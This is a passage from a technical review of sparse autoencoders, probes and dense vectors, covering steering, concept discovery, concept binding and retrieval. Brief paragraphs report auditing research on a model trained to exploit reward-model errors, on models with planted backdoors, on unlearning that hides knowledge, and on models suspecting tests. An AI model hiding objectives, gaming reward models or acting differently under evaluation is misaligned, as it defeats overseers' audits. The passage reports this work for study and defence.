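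Arad, Mueller and Belinkov offered an explanation for poor steering with sparse autoencoders in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025). Some latents respond to a recognisable pattern in the input and some have a recognisable effect on the output, but few do both. Choosing a latent by the texts that activate it therefore often yields one that steers badly. The paper's "output score" measures whether strengthening a latent makes the tokens it should promote more likely. Filtering out latents with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold, which made sparse autoencoders competitive with methods that train on labelled examples.

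Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the published descriptions as well. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for a tag that this share predicted. Their formula penalises false alarms heavily, so for a tag on 1 per cent of posts, one false alarm counts about as much as ten missed posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

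On several forums, the latents Jørgensen and Hansen chose in Gemma 2 9B steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. When they instead took 100 random latents with their published labels, they reproduced the weak AxBench result. The chosen latents also beat random ones when both kept their published labels, so better labels were not the only reason for the improvement. Surprisingly, the output score added little, because most latents that closely matched a common topic already steered towards it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that few latents both respond to a concept and produce it, though the strict matching may have already removed most of the latents that respond to a concept without producing it.

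The comparison with LoRA is not fair, however, because Jørgensen and Hansen used the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had obtained on other concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the published labels, so the tags were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The procedure also keeps only the concepts for which it finds a good latent, so it doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards a concept it drops. And because it relies on thousands of tagged posts, it loses the advantage of needing no labels.

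Even with these latents, steering scored lower than prompting. The gap almost disappeared in the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap must come from steered answers being less fluent or following the instruction less well. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage". They also point out that prompting has an advantage over every other method because developers train these models to follow instructions. But some uses of steering have no good prompt. For example, if an auditor wants a model to stop suspecting a test, telling it that there is no test could easily make it more suspicious.

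Researchers are still looking for quicker ways to tell which latents will steer a model. In a preliminary note from May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will. This fits the argument by Arad and colleagues that a latent's downstream effects matter more for steering than what activates it.

Using neurons to steer and detect concepts may require neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap used the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and estimates of the concepts they contribute to the output. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity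 search, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

This result changes the ranking in AxBench, where every steering vector came from either a dictionary or training examples. It also suggests that a careful search can make up for a lot of training, since the search considered both what activates a neuron and what the neuron does. Latents chosen only by their labels were not searched this way. A fair comparison would let the same agent choose among neurons and latents, and would count the compute used by the agent and by dictionary training.

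### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Detection and steering tests both start with a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that this explains most of the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders, because such tests compare them with vectors fitted directly to the task. They argued that sparse autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody has named.

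Probes can't compete at discovery because they need labels, but sparse codes aren't the only method that works without them. Principal components, clusters, neurons and a language model that reads the data can all suggest concepts too. To show that sparse codes are good at discovery, researchers have to compare them with these alternatives.

*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison between collections of images. Both collections might contain photographs of dogs, for example, but about 5 per cent of the images also show motorcycles in one collection and surfboards in the other. The task is to name these differences without knowing what to look for. LatentDiff encodes every image as a sparse code and compares the distribution of each latent's strengths in the two collections. It ranks the latents by how much the distributions differ, uses the averages to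 tell which collection has more of each concept, and reports the names of the top latents.

The rival method, VisDiff, captions images and asks a language model to summarise the differences. The researchers scored each answer by how close it was to the correct term in a text embedding space, where an exact match scores 1. Over 90 pairs of collections, the sparse method averaged 0.548 and VisDiff 0.298. VisDiff also tended to do worse as the differing images became rarer, while the sparse method showed almost no such trend.

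Flora and colleagues blame random sampling for much of this weakness. If 5 per cent of the images in a collection show motorcycles, a random sample of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of missing them all. The sparse method avoids this because encoding an image takes little enough compute that it can encode the whole collection. Its advantage over VisDiff may therefore come largely from using every image, which a dense method could also do.

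The researchers built a dense method of this kind. It trains a classifier on the dense embeddings to tell the two collections apart, picks out the images most typical of each, and captions only those, usually fewer than ten. It can find differences that the dictionary has no latent for. The researchers recommend combining the two methods' lists of candidates, so their evidence supports using sparse codes for a first search that takes little compute more than it supports replacing dense vectors with them. The hidden differences in this test were all everyday objects, which a dictionary is more likely to contain than something rare.

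Audits of language models are a harder test of discovery. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Sparse autoencoders can therefore contribute to an audit, but the exercise doesn't show how much the teams would have found without them.

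Written descriptions are another alternative to sparse codes for discovering concepts. Like sparse codes, they don't require anyone to name the concept first. Agents with natural language autoencoders, which produce such descriptions, did well in the auditing test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. This weakens the case for sparse codes as the natural tool for discovery.

Neurons have a practical advantage when an auditor also has a copy of the model from before its last round of training, because both versions have the same neurons and the auditor can compare them one by one to see which changed. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models with planted backdoors, models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The researchers also examined models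 that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Candidate concepts found with a dictionary still need checking. In the neutrino model, some of the dictionary's latents varied with the direction of the event, a property the researchers had not specified, but none of them passed the test for confounding properties. The dictionary separated events with clean signals from noisy ones better than principal components, which combined the two in a single direction. However, the latent for clean, bright events passed all the tests in only three of four training runs, and the latent for noisy events in only one. If Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues had accepted every plausible latent from a single run, they would have reported several discoveries that failed further checks.

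### Task performance and the network's own representation

A dense probe would often beat a single latent even if the network built its vectors entirely from sparse features. If the activation vector is x = a1 z1 + a2 z2 + ... + aM zM, the reading of a probe w is

w · x = (w · a1) z1 + (w · a2) z2 + ... + (w · aM) zM

A probe's output is a weighted sum of all the features. Suppose the network has separate features for weapons, fraud and evading the police, and someone trains a probe for "harmful intent". The probe can give all three a positive weight, but no single latent covers the concept. The probe would then score better because the researcher chose a broad category, so its score wouldn't be evidence that the network has one direction for harmful intent. The detection results also don't confirm that the separate features exist, since a probe can do well either way.

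Detecting a concept also doesn't show that the network uses it. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed the latent for clean, bright events from PolarBERT's vectors. This increased the average error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for unrelated latents that were active about as often. Replacing the whole vector with an average one changed the estimate by 56 degrees. Adding the latent to noisy events made no difference either, so the head that estimates direction apparently doesn't use it.

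They then trained a second component on the same vectors to predict how large the direction error would be. This one did depend on the latent for clean, bright events. The same latent can thus be irrelevant to one part of a system and important to another, so whether "the network" uses a concept depends on which part is meant.

A strong effect can also be misleading about whether a model uses a concept. Another latent in PolarBERT became stronger on average as events became brighter, and setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15.0 degrees for bright events and 10.9 degrees for dim ones. But raising the latent's strength also increased the error, which was smallest at the natural value. The rest of the vector seems to work properly in the direction head only when this latent is at its usual strength, and the head doesn't seem to use the latent as a measure of brightness.

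Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues more broadly against inferring representations from steering results. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that makes common language models perform four different tasks, including writing responses with a negative tone, depending on how strongly one adds it. This could not happen if adding more of a direction simply meant more of one concept. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third one.

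Thresholds in the network could produce such effects. Suppose two neurons read the same direction at strength α, and their combined push towards a negative tone is

ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2)

The push is 0 at strength 1, 1 at strength 2, and 0 again at strength 3. Other neurons with higher thresholds could then start pushing towards a different task.

A defender of linear representations could reply that Hewitt searched for vectors with this odd property, and that a difference in means or a latent might behave more regularly. Hewitt sees no reason to consider those vectors more natural, and asks anyone who does to define "natural" precisely. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and the experiment does not establish that ordinary steering vectors are this irregular. But it does show that a vector can reliably steer a model towards a concept at one strength without being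 the model's direction for that concept. The steering rankings therefore compare how well methods change a model's output, and other evidence is needed to show what the model represents.

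## How each representation handles combinations of concepts

Most tests of detection and steering involve one concept at a time, but texts and pictures usually combine several. A representation may need to add concepts, so that "military aid" has the properties of both "military" and "aid". It may need to bind properties to objects, so that it distinguishes a red square beside a blue circle from a blue square beside a red circle. It may also need to represent combinations that never occurred in training. These are separate abilities, and a method that adds concepts well can still fail to bind properties to the right objects.

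### Adding concepts

Word-vector arithmetic such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" works if the same change in meaning always shifts the vector by about the same amount. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tested whether this also holds for whole sentences, such as "the actor will see the chef". In the text embedding model ModernBERT, replacing one subject with another shifted the vector in nearly the same direction in different sentences (cosine similarity 0.89).

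Zhang and McCoy also made the usual analogy test stricter by keeping all the inputs as possible answers. Researchers often exclude the three input words, which can hide cases where the result of the arithmetic is closest to one of them. In small networks trained to copy or reverse lists of numbers, the arithmetic still found the right list 99.2 per cent of the time.

Sparse codes can add concepts too, but sparsity alone doesn't make them good at it. Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues (2015), in *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space*, converted dense vectors for about 54,000 words and phrases into sparse codes without negative strengths. Besides the usual reconstruction error and L1 penalty, their training loss included a term for each phrase, such as

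|z(military aid) − ½ (z(military) + z(aid))|²

The method used by Fyshe and colleagues pushes the code for a phrase towards the average of its words' codes. They trained it on two-thirds of about 14,000 adjective-noun phrases, then predicted the vectors of the remaining phrases from their words. They also asked people to find the odd one out among six words, five of which had high strengths on the same entry of the code. Random guesses would be correct 16.7 per cent of the time.

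| Method | Correct phrase ranked first | Odd word found | Correlation with people's similarity ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense vectors | 20% | 17.6% | 0.54 |
| Ordinary sparse code | 16% | 86.2% | 0.45 |
| Sparse code trained for phrases | 26% | 88.9% | 0.59 |

The ordinary sparse code was far more readable than the dense vectors but worse at combining words. After it was trained for phrases, it combined words better than the dense vectors and was no less readable than before. The test phrases often contained words from the training phrases, so the results mostly concern new pairs of familiar words.

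Averaging also goes wrong when a word has several senses, because it keeps senses that the other word in the phrase should rule out. People rated "large number" and "great majority" as very similar, but the codes for the two phrases shared none of their ten strongest entries. The strongest entry for "great majority" was about political candidates, and one of the strongest for "large number" was about names and addresses.

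Sparse autoencoders have no such training for phrases. Bolik and colleagues found that an adjective can deactivate many of a noun's latents. A TopK autoencoder can't just add the latents for "yellow" to those for "shovel", because it always has the same number of active latents and each new one must replace another. In other designs, the reason for the loss is less clear. In Bolik and colleagues' study, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer had readings close to zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative readings. The adjective therefore seems to remove what activated these latents more often than it directly suppresses them.

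### Which colour belongs to which shape

A red square beside a blue circle activates the same four features as a blue square beside a red circle, which is the binding problem that Hinton and colleagues described. If a vector is just the sum of the active features' directions, the two scenes also have the same vector, so no decoder can tell them apart.

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product, which multiplies vectors before adding them. To bind a colour to a shape, one multiplies every entry of the colour's vector by every entry of the shape's vector and arranges the results in a matrix. Let "red" be (1, 0) and "blue" (0, 1), and let "square" be (1, 0) and "circle" (0, 1). The rows of the matrix then stand for red and blue, and the columns for square and circle. A red square gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and a blue circle gives [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. Adding the matrices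 for the objects in each scene gives different results:

| Scene | Matrix | Row totals | Column totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The four-feature code contains only the row and column totals, which are the same for both scenes. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "square" picks out the first column, which gives the square's colour. The result is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second. The method is exact as long as no shape's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

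With such simple vectors, the matrix has one entry for each pairing, so it is no more compact than a separate unit for every coloured shape. Dense vectors can make the matrix more compact. Suppose we want to represent 50,000 words, each of which can have any of four roles in a sentence, such as subject or object. Representing every pairing separately would take 200,000 units. If each word has a vector of 128 numbers and each role a vector of four, the matrix has only 512 entries, although reading a word from it is harder if many words have similar vectors.

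The roles also need to be chosen carefully. If a scene contains a large red square and a small blue square, binding each property to "first object" or "second object" shows which square is large, whereas binding them all to "square" doesn't.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks of the time could not explain why thought is systematic. For example, anyone who understands "the doctor helped the lawyer" can also understand "the lawyer helped the doctor". This is expected in a symbol system because the same parts and rules produce both sentences. A network that only links active units could learn one without the other. If a network did have suitable parts and rules, they argued, it would merely implement a symbol system.

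The tensor product answers the claim that vectors can't represent structure. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not present in the network as separate items, so they can't cause the network's behaviour the way symbols do in a classical system. They also pointed out that networks can have this structure but don't have to, which leaves systematicity unexplained.

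Supporters of neural networks can accept that a network implements symbols. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks develop symbolic structure on their own during ordinary training. Researchers can test whether this happens and whether the structure affects behaviour.

### How language models bind

A transformer has a separate vector for each token, which gives it a way to bind concepts without multiplying them. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that state where two people live, for example Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. They proposed that the model adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the vectors of each person and country:

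Alice + person tag 1, France + country tag 1
Bob + person tag 2, Thailand + country tag 2

The model answers where Bob lives by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many prompts, then used it to swap the tags in LLaMA 30B. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer after the swap.

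| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. The second result is especially convincing because, if the swaps merely damaged the vectors, swapping both sets should do more harm than swapping one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

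The tags also worked across tasks. On a task with three people and three countries, tags taken from questions about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for the task's own tags and 33 per cent for guessing. However, Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

This mechanism relies on addition, but it works only while the tokens have separate vectors. The sum of the vectors for all four words would contain the same words and tags whether Alice lived in France or Thailand. A list of all the latents active anywhere in a text would also lose the pairing, even if the dictionary had latents for the tags. To recover it, a reader would need to know which latents were active on which token.

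Later research suggests that the tags largely reflect order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* identifies directions that encode whether an entity or attribute comes first, second or third, and reports that these directions play a causal role in binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes that a model can also find the answer by looking for the group that contains the name in the question, or by following a pointer directly to the answer. Language models therefore probably use more than one mechanism for binding.

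Separate tokens don't help if one vector has to represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested whether such vectors have the form

x = W (f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + ...) + b

Each f is the vector for a word or letter, each r is the vector for its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b convert the resulting matrix into a vector of the right length. The researchers chose the roles and fitted everything else to the network's vectors. They then replaced the original vector in the network with the fitted one and checked whether the output stayed the same.

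The first experiments used small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the fitted vectors produced the right output at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten training runs. When every letter had the same role, the fit was poor. But giving every letter the same role worked well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The networks therefore seem to represent order when their task requires it. Having more roles doesn't explain the good fits, because a scheme with 729 roles did worse than the one that counted positions from both ends, which had 21.

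McCoy and colleagues report similar structure in seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. When they edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This weakens the objection that the parts of a tensor product can't affect behaviour, although Fodor and McLaughlin could still deny that changing a vector amounts to moving a symbol.

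The formula also worked for new combinations of word and role. When it was fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject, it still worked for those sentences. This would be surprising if the model had an unrelated direction for every combination.

These experiments used simple sentences with roles that the researchers supplied, so they don't show how well the formula describes ordinary text. Zhang and McCoy fitted the same kind of formula to sentences with one subject, one verb and one object. It explained over 90 per cent of the variance in each of three embedding models, but for three language models they report only that it explained over 60 per cent. The unexplained variance may include information that matters for other tasks.

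### When a combination gets its own latent

A sparse dictionary can describe a tensor product if it has one latent for each pairing, such as "actor as subject" and "actor as object". Zhang and McCoy calculated the weights of such an autoencoder directly from their fitted formula, and it explained an average of 96 per cent of the variance in the six models. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, but the list of latents doesn't show that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" share a part. The dictionary also has no latent for a pairing absent from its training data.

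A dictionary may also learn a latent for "red square" just because the two properties often occur together. Suppose "red" and "square" have perpendicular directions r and s of length one, and each has strength 1 when present. As in feature absorption, a combined latent, here with a direction halfway between r and s, lowers the total strength needed from 2 to 1.41. A one-pass encoder can use it alongside separate latents for "red" and "square":

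"red" = ReLU(r · x − s · x)
"square" = ReLU(s · x − r · x)
"red square" = 1.41 × ReLU(r · x + s · x − 1)

A red square activates only the combined latent, and an object that is red or square but not both activates only the latent for that property.

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so the combination must also be common enough to get its own. With λ = 0.2, and allowing for shrinkage, the combined latent lowers the training loss by about 0.107 whenever a red square occurs. Using that latent instead for a missing feature of strength 1, perpendicular to the others, would lower the loss by 0.81 whenever that feature occurred. Training therefore favours "red square" if red squares are more than about 7.6 times as common as the missing feature. As a dictionary grows, the features it still lacks become rarer, so more combinations are common enough to get a latent.

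Such a latent doesn't solve the binding problem. If the network represents a blue square beside a red circle as just the sum of "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", the formula above wrongly activates the "red square" latent. A latent can show which colour belongs to which shape only if the network's vector contains that information.

### Combinations missing from training

A detector can also learn to rely on which concepts occurred together in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by withholding combinations of familiar features. In their simplest design, each training input contains features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and each test input contains features 1 and 3.

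The three evenly spaced directions for "French", "legal" and "about food" show why a probe can be perfect in training and fail on the new pair. Suppose every training text is either French and legal or legal and about food, in varying strengths, and the probe has to detect French. The three directions add up to zero, so any linear probe's readings for them must do so too. To classify every possible training text correctly, the probe has to ignore "legal", since it occurs in both groups. Its readings for "French" and "about food" must then be equal and opposite:

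score = (strength of "French") − (strength of "about food")

The probe classifies a text as French if its score is positive. This is always right in training, where "French" and "about food" never occur together. But the probe will wrongly classify a French text about food as not French if "about food" is the stronger feature. A search for a sparse code without negative strengths would find both features in that text, because the vector still contains the information.

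For larger tests, Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated artificial vectors from 50 to 10,000 known features, typically with ten active at once. In training, the target feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test only with features from the second half. They compared linear probes and sparse autoencoders with FISTA, a method that searches for a new code for each input. FISTA starts with every strength at zero and repeatedly updates them all:

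zi ← zi + η ai · (x − x′)

Here x′ is the vector rebuilt so far and η sets the size of each step. After each update, the method moves every strength slightly towards zero, which keeps most of them at zero. It also uses the previous change in the strengths to speed up the search. Each update depends on what is still missing from the reconstruction, so the method doesn't keep using overlapping features to account for the same part of the vector. The method usually takes 100 to 300 rounds for each input, while an autoencoder makes a single pass.

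When the researchers gave FISTA the true dictionary, a classifier using its codes was about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations, however many features there were. The vectors therefore contained enough information to solve the task. Without the true dictionary, they alternated between searching for codes with FISTA and improving the dictionary. This method reached 92 per cent accuracy with up to 500 features, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe. The autoencoders' codes had no consistent advantage over the original vectors.

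An autoencoder could fail because its encoder activates the wrong latents or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's dictionary but replaced the encoder with FISTA. They then matched latents to features and measured the correlation between the recovered and true strengths. The correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 with most of the autoencoders' dictionaries, while the alternating method reached 0.75 to 0.95 when it learned a good dictionary. They conclude that badly learned directions are the main problem.

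TopK was an exception. With 100 features, its directions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA reached a correlation of 0.87 using them. But only about half of the latents that TopK's own encoder activated were correct. Here the encoder seems to have been the larger problem, so the main problem depends on the type of autoencoder and the number of features.

With 5,000 features, the autoencoders and the alternating method both learned poor directions, with an average similarity to the true ones of only about 0.2 to 0.35. But Barin-Pacela and colleagues used just 5,000 training inputs when they varied the number of features. With 10,000 features and ten active per input, each feature would appear only about five times on average. Real dictionaries are trained on millions or billions of vectors. They also tried up to 100,000 inputs with 100 features. The extra data barely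 helped the ReLU and TopK autoencoders and made JumpReLU worse, but this doesn't show what more data would do for thousands of features.

The artificial vectors were also crowded, with only 47 dimensions for 100 features. That is close to the minimum needed to recover ten active features, according to the compressed-sensing formula with the constant the researchers found. In tests with up to 200 features, more dimensions helped the autoencoders, but their correlations levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, so crowding alone doesn't explain their failure.

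Barin-Pacela and colleagues then applied the alternating method to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 2,048 and 16,384 latents. For each model, they trained classifiers on eight datasets, including product reviews, news topics and computer code. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Original vector | Sparse autoencoder | FISTA with its own dictionary |
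|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the original vector on six. Its average advantage over the original vector was less than 0.2 points on both models. A slower search such as FISTA can therefore recover what an autoencoder loses on these tasks, but the gain over the dense vector is too small to give much reason to prefer a sparse code for classification.

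These datasets don't test new combinations, since the training and test texts come from the same sources. Sparse probes did worse than dense ones on the shifted data used by Kantamneni and colleagues. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that poor dictionaries explain this result, but they have shown this failure only on artificial vectors. They know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text. To build one, researchers could remove every French legal text from the data used to train the dictionary and the probe, keep plenty of other French texts and other legal texts, and test on the texts they removed.

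## Sparse and dense vectors in search

Search engines also have to handle new combinations, because a query can ask for a group of documents that nobody has put together before. They use both dense and sparse vectors to do this, so researchers can compare the two by checking whether each returns the right documents.

### One vector per text, or a list of weighted words

In dense retrieval, a model computes one embedding for each document in advance. When a query arrives, the model embeds it too, and the search engine returns the documents whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the query's embedding.

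Older search engines use an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index of a book. A search for "womb growth" only requires reading two lists. The standard scoring formula, BM25, gives a document more credit for query words that are rare in the collection and frequent in the document. But it can't match "womb" with a document that only uses the word "uterus".

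Learned sparse retrieval keeps the index but lets a network choose the words and their weights. In *SPLADE* (2021), Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant did this with BERT, a language model that can guess hidden words from a vocabulary of 30,522 terms. For each token i of a text and each term j, BERT computes a score rᵢⱼ for how well the term fits there. The term's weight for the whole text is

wⱼ = log(1 + ReLU(r₁ⱼ)) + log(1 + ReLU(r₂ⱼ)) + ...

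SPLADE applies a logarithm to term weights so that a few terms don't dominate. A document's score is the dot product of its term weights and the query's. For a page about correcting bow legs, SPLADE gave "bow" a weight of 2.56 and added related terms that the page doesn't contain, such as "treatment" at 0.35. It also added "arrow", which relates to a different sense of "bow", at 0.7.

Training squares each term's average weight and penalises the sum. Two terms with average weights of 0.2 each add 0.08 to the penalty, while one with 0.4 and one with zero add 0.16. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases. Squaring therefore discourages very long lists, which take the most time to read.

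Formal and colleagues tested SPLADE on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages. They scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if none was in the top ten. SPLADE averaged 0.322, compared with 0.184 for BM25 and 0.335 for the best dense system. A version with 18 nonzero weights per document still averaged 0.296.

### Sets of documents that no query can retrieve

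Suppose the embeddings of four documents, A, B, C and D, lie in that order around the unit circle. A query's top two results are the documents closest to it in angle, so they are always neighbours, and no query can rank A and C above B and D.

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any number of dimensions. The argument starts with a table that has a row for each query and a column for each document, with a plus sign if the document is relevant and a minus sign if it isn't. A second table holds the dot product of each query vector with each document vector. If the vectors have d dimensions, each row of the second table is a weighted sum of the same d rows, which list the documents' coordinates, so the table's rank is at most d.

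Each query also needs a threshold between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. Subtracting the thresholds raises the rank by at most one, because each query subtracts a multiple of the same row of ones. The result has the required plus and minus signs and a rank of at most d + 1. The smallest rank that any table with those signs can have is called the sign rank, so

d ≥ sign rank − 1

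If the sign rank is too high for d, no choice of embeddings can answer every query correctly.

This limit is weaker than it sounds. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite earlier proofs that if queries can ask for any set of k documents, the sign rank is only 2k + 1, however large the collection. Four dimensions are therefore enough for pairs. To see why, give document number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents a and b, we want the score

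−(t − a)²(t − b)²

which is zero for those two and negative for all others. Multiplied out, it is a weighted sum of t, t², t³ and t⁴ plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The four weights are the query vector. But with a million documents, the last coordinate reaches 10²⁴, and rounding errors would swamp the differences between scores.

Weller and colleagues' later argument therefore requires a gap. All vectors have length one, and every relevant document must score at least 2γ more than every irrelevant one. If two queries ask for different sets, one must put some document i at least 2γ above some document j, and the other must do the reverse. This is possible only if the query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of such vectors fit into d dimensions:

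number of sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

With a million documents and a gap of 0.2, vectors must have at least 12 dimensions to retrieve any pair of documents, 425 for any set of 100, and 3,296 for any set of 1,000.

The last two figures are misleading, because that gap is impossible in any number of dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues show that the largest possible gap is about 1/√k, or 0.1 for sets of 100. With a gap of 0.1, the earlier formula gives 335 dimensions instead of 425. They also prove that, ignoring constants, about k × log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient for a gap of this order with n documents. This expression, which also appears in compressed sensing, gives about 920 here. Because it grows slowly with n, they conclude that dense retrieval doesn't need high dimensions even for huge collections.

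Weller and colleagues also tried to find the limit by experiment, adjusting the vectors directly until every pair was retrievable. This worked for up to 10 documents in four dimensions and 626 documents in 45 dimensions. They extrapolated a limit of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions. But the polynomial construction works for any number of documents in four dimensions, or in five if the vectors must have length one. The experiment therefore partly measures how well the training method finds a solution. Bangachev and colleagues succeeded in far fewer dimensions with a different loss.

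### How the systems scored on LIMIT

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short documents that list what fictional people like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two documents are correct. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

*Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later tested more systems, including a newer SPLADE. Both papers included a multi-vector system, which keeps a vector for every token. To score a document, it finds each query token's highest dot product with any token in the document, then adds these up. The table shows the share of correct documents that appeared in the top 100 results.

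| System | Type | Weller and colleagues | Clavié and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | Dense | 5% | not tested |
| Gemini Embed | Dense | 10% | not tested |
| Promptriever | Dense | 19% | not tested |
| Contriever | Dense | not tested | 5% |
| SPLADE-v3 | Learned sparse | not tested | 81% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Multi-vector | 55% | 87% |
| BM25 | Word matching | 94% | 96% |

The two scores for the multi-vector system differ so much that the teams probably used different settings, but the dense systems are far behind in either case.

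Too few dimensions can't be the main reason dense models do badly on this test. In a version of it with only the 46 relevant documents, vectors adjusted directly can retrieve every pair using 12 dimensions. Yet the best dense model, with 4,096 dimensions, put only 54 per cent of the correct documents in the top two. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on the test queries themselves, 32 dimensions were enough to put 98 per cent in the top ten. When they trained it on similar queries about other things, the figure never rose above 3 per cent. Good embeddings therefore exist, but the models don't learn a general way to produce them. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that dense systems also fall far short of what their document embeddings allow on more realistic benchmarks.

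LIMIT also favours exact word matching, since the queries repeat words from the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, to below the scores of most of the dense models, while Qwen3's fell by 39 per cent.

The theoretical case for multi-vector systems is stronger. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs queries and documents for which single-vector embeddings need exponentially many dimensions but multi-vector embeddings don't. Single vectors with 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when each query has at most k relevant documents, so some queries in the construction must have an enormous number of relevant documents.

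### Making a dense embedding sparse

An engine can also keep its dense model and convert the embeddings with a sparse autoencoder. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, did this with 4,096-number embeddings from NV-Embed-V2, keeping 32 active latents per text. Reconstruction alone doesn't teach an autoencoder which differences matter for search, so they added a contrastive loss for each code zᵢ in a training batch:

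−log [exp(zᵢ · zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ · z₁) + exp(zᵢ · z₂) + ...)]

This is low when a text's code has a much larger dot product with itself than with the other codes. Wen and colleagues call the result contrastive sparse representation. The table compares it with the original embeddings, an ordinary autoencoder, and Stella, a dense model trained so that the first 256 numbers of its embeddings can be used on their own. The first column of scores gives accuracy in classifying banking questions. The other three measure search, and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

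| Embedding | Nonzero numbers | Banking77 | FiQA | NFCorpus | SciFact | Relative search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense | 4,096 | 92.2 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 77.9 | 37.6 |
| Shortened dense (Stella) | 256 | 86.1 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 77.5 | 2.6 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 32 | 88.1 | 49.2 | 35.1 | 66.0 | 1 |
| Contrastive sparse | 32 | 91.0 | 57.5 | 38.1 | 71.2 | 1 |
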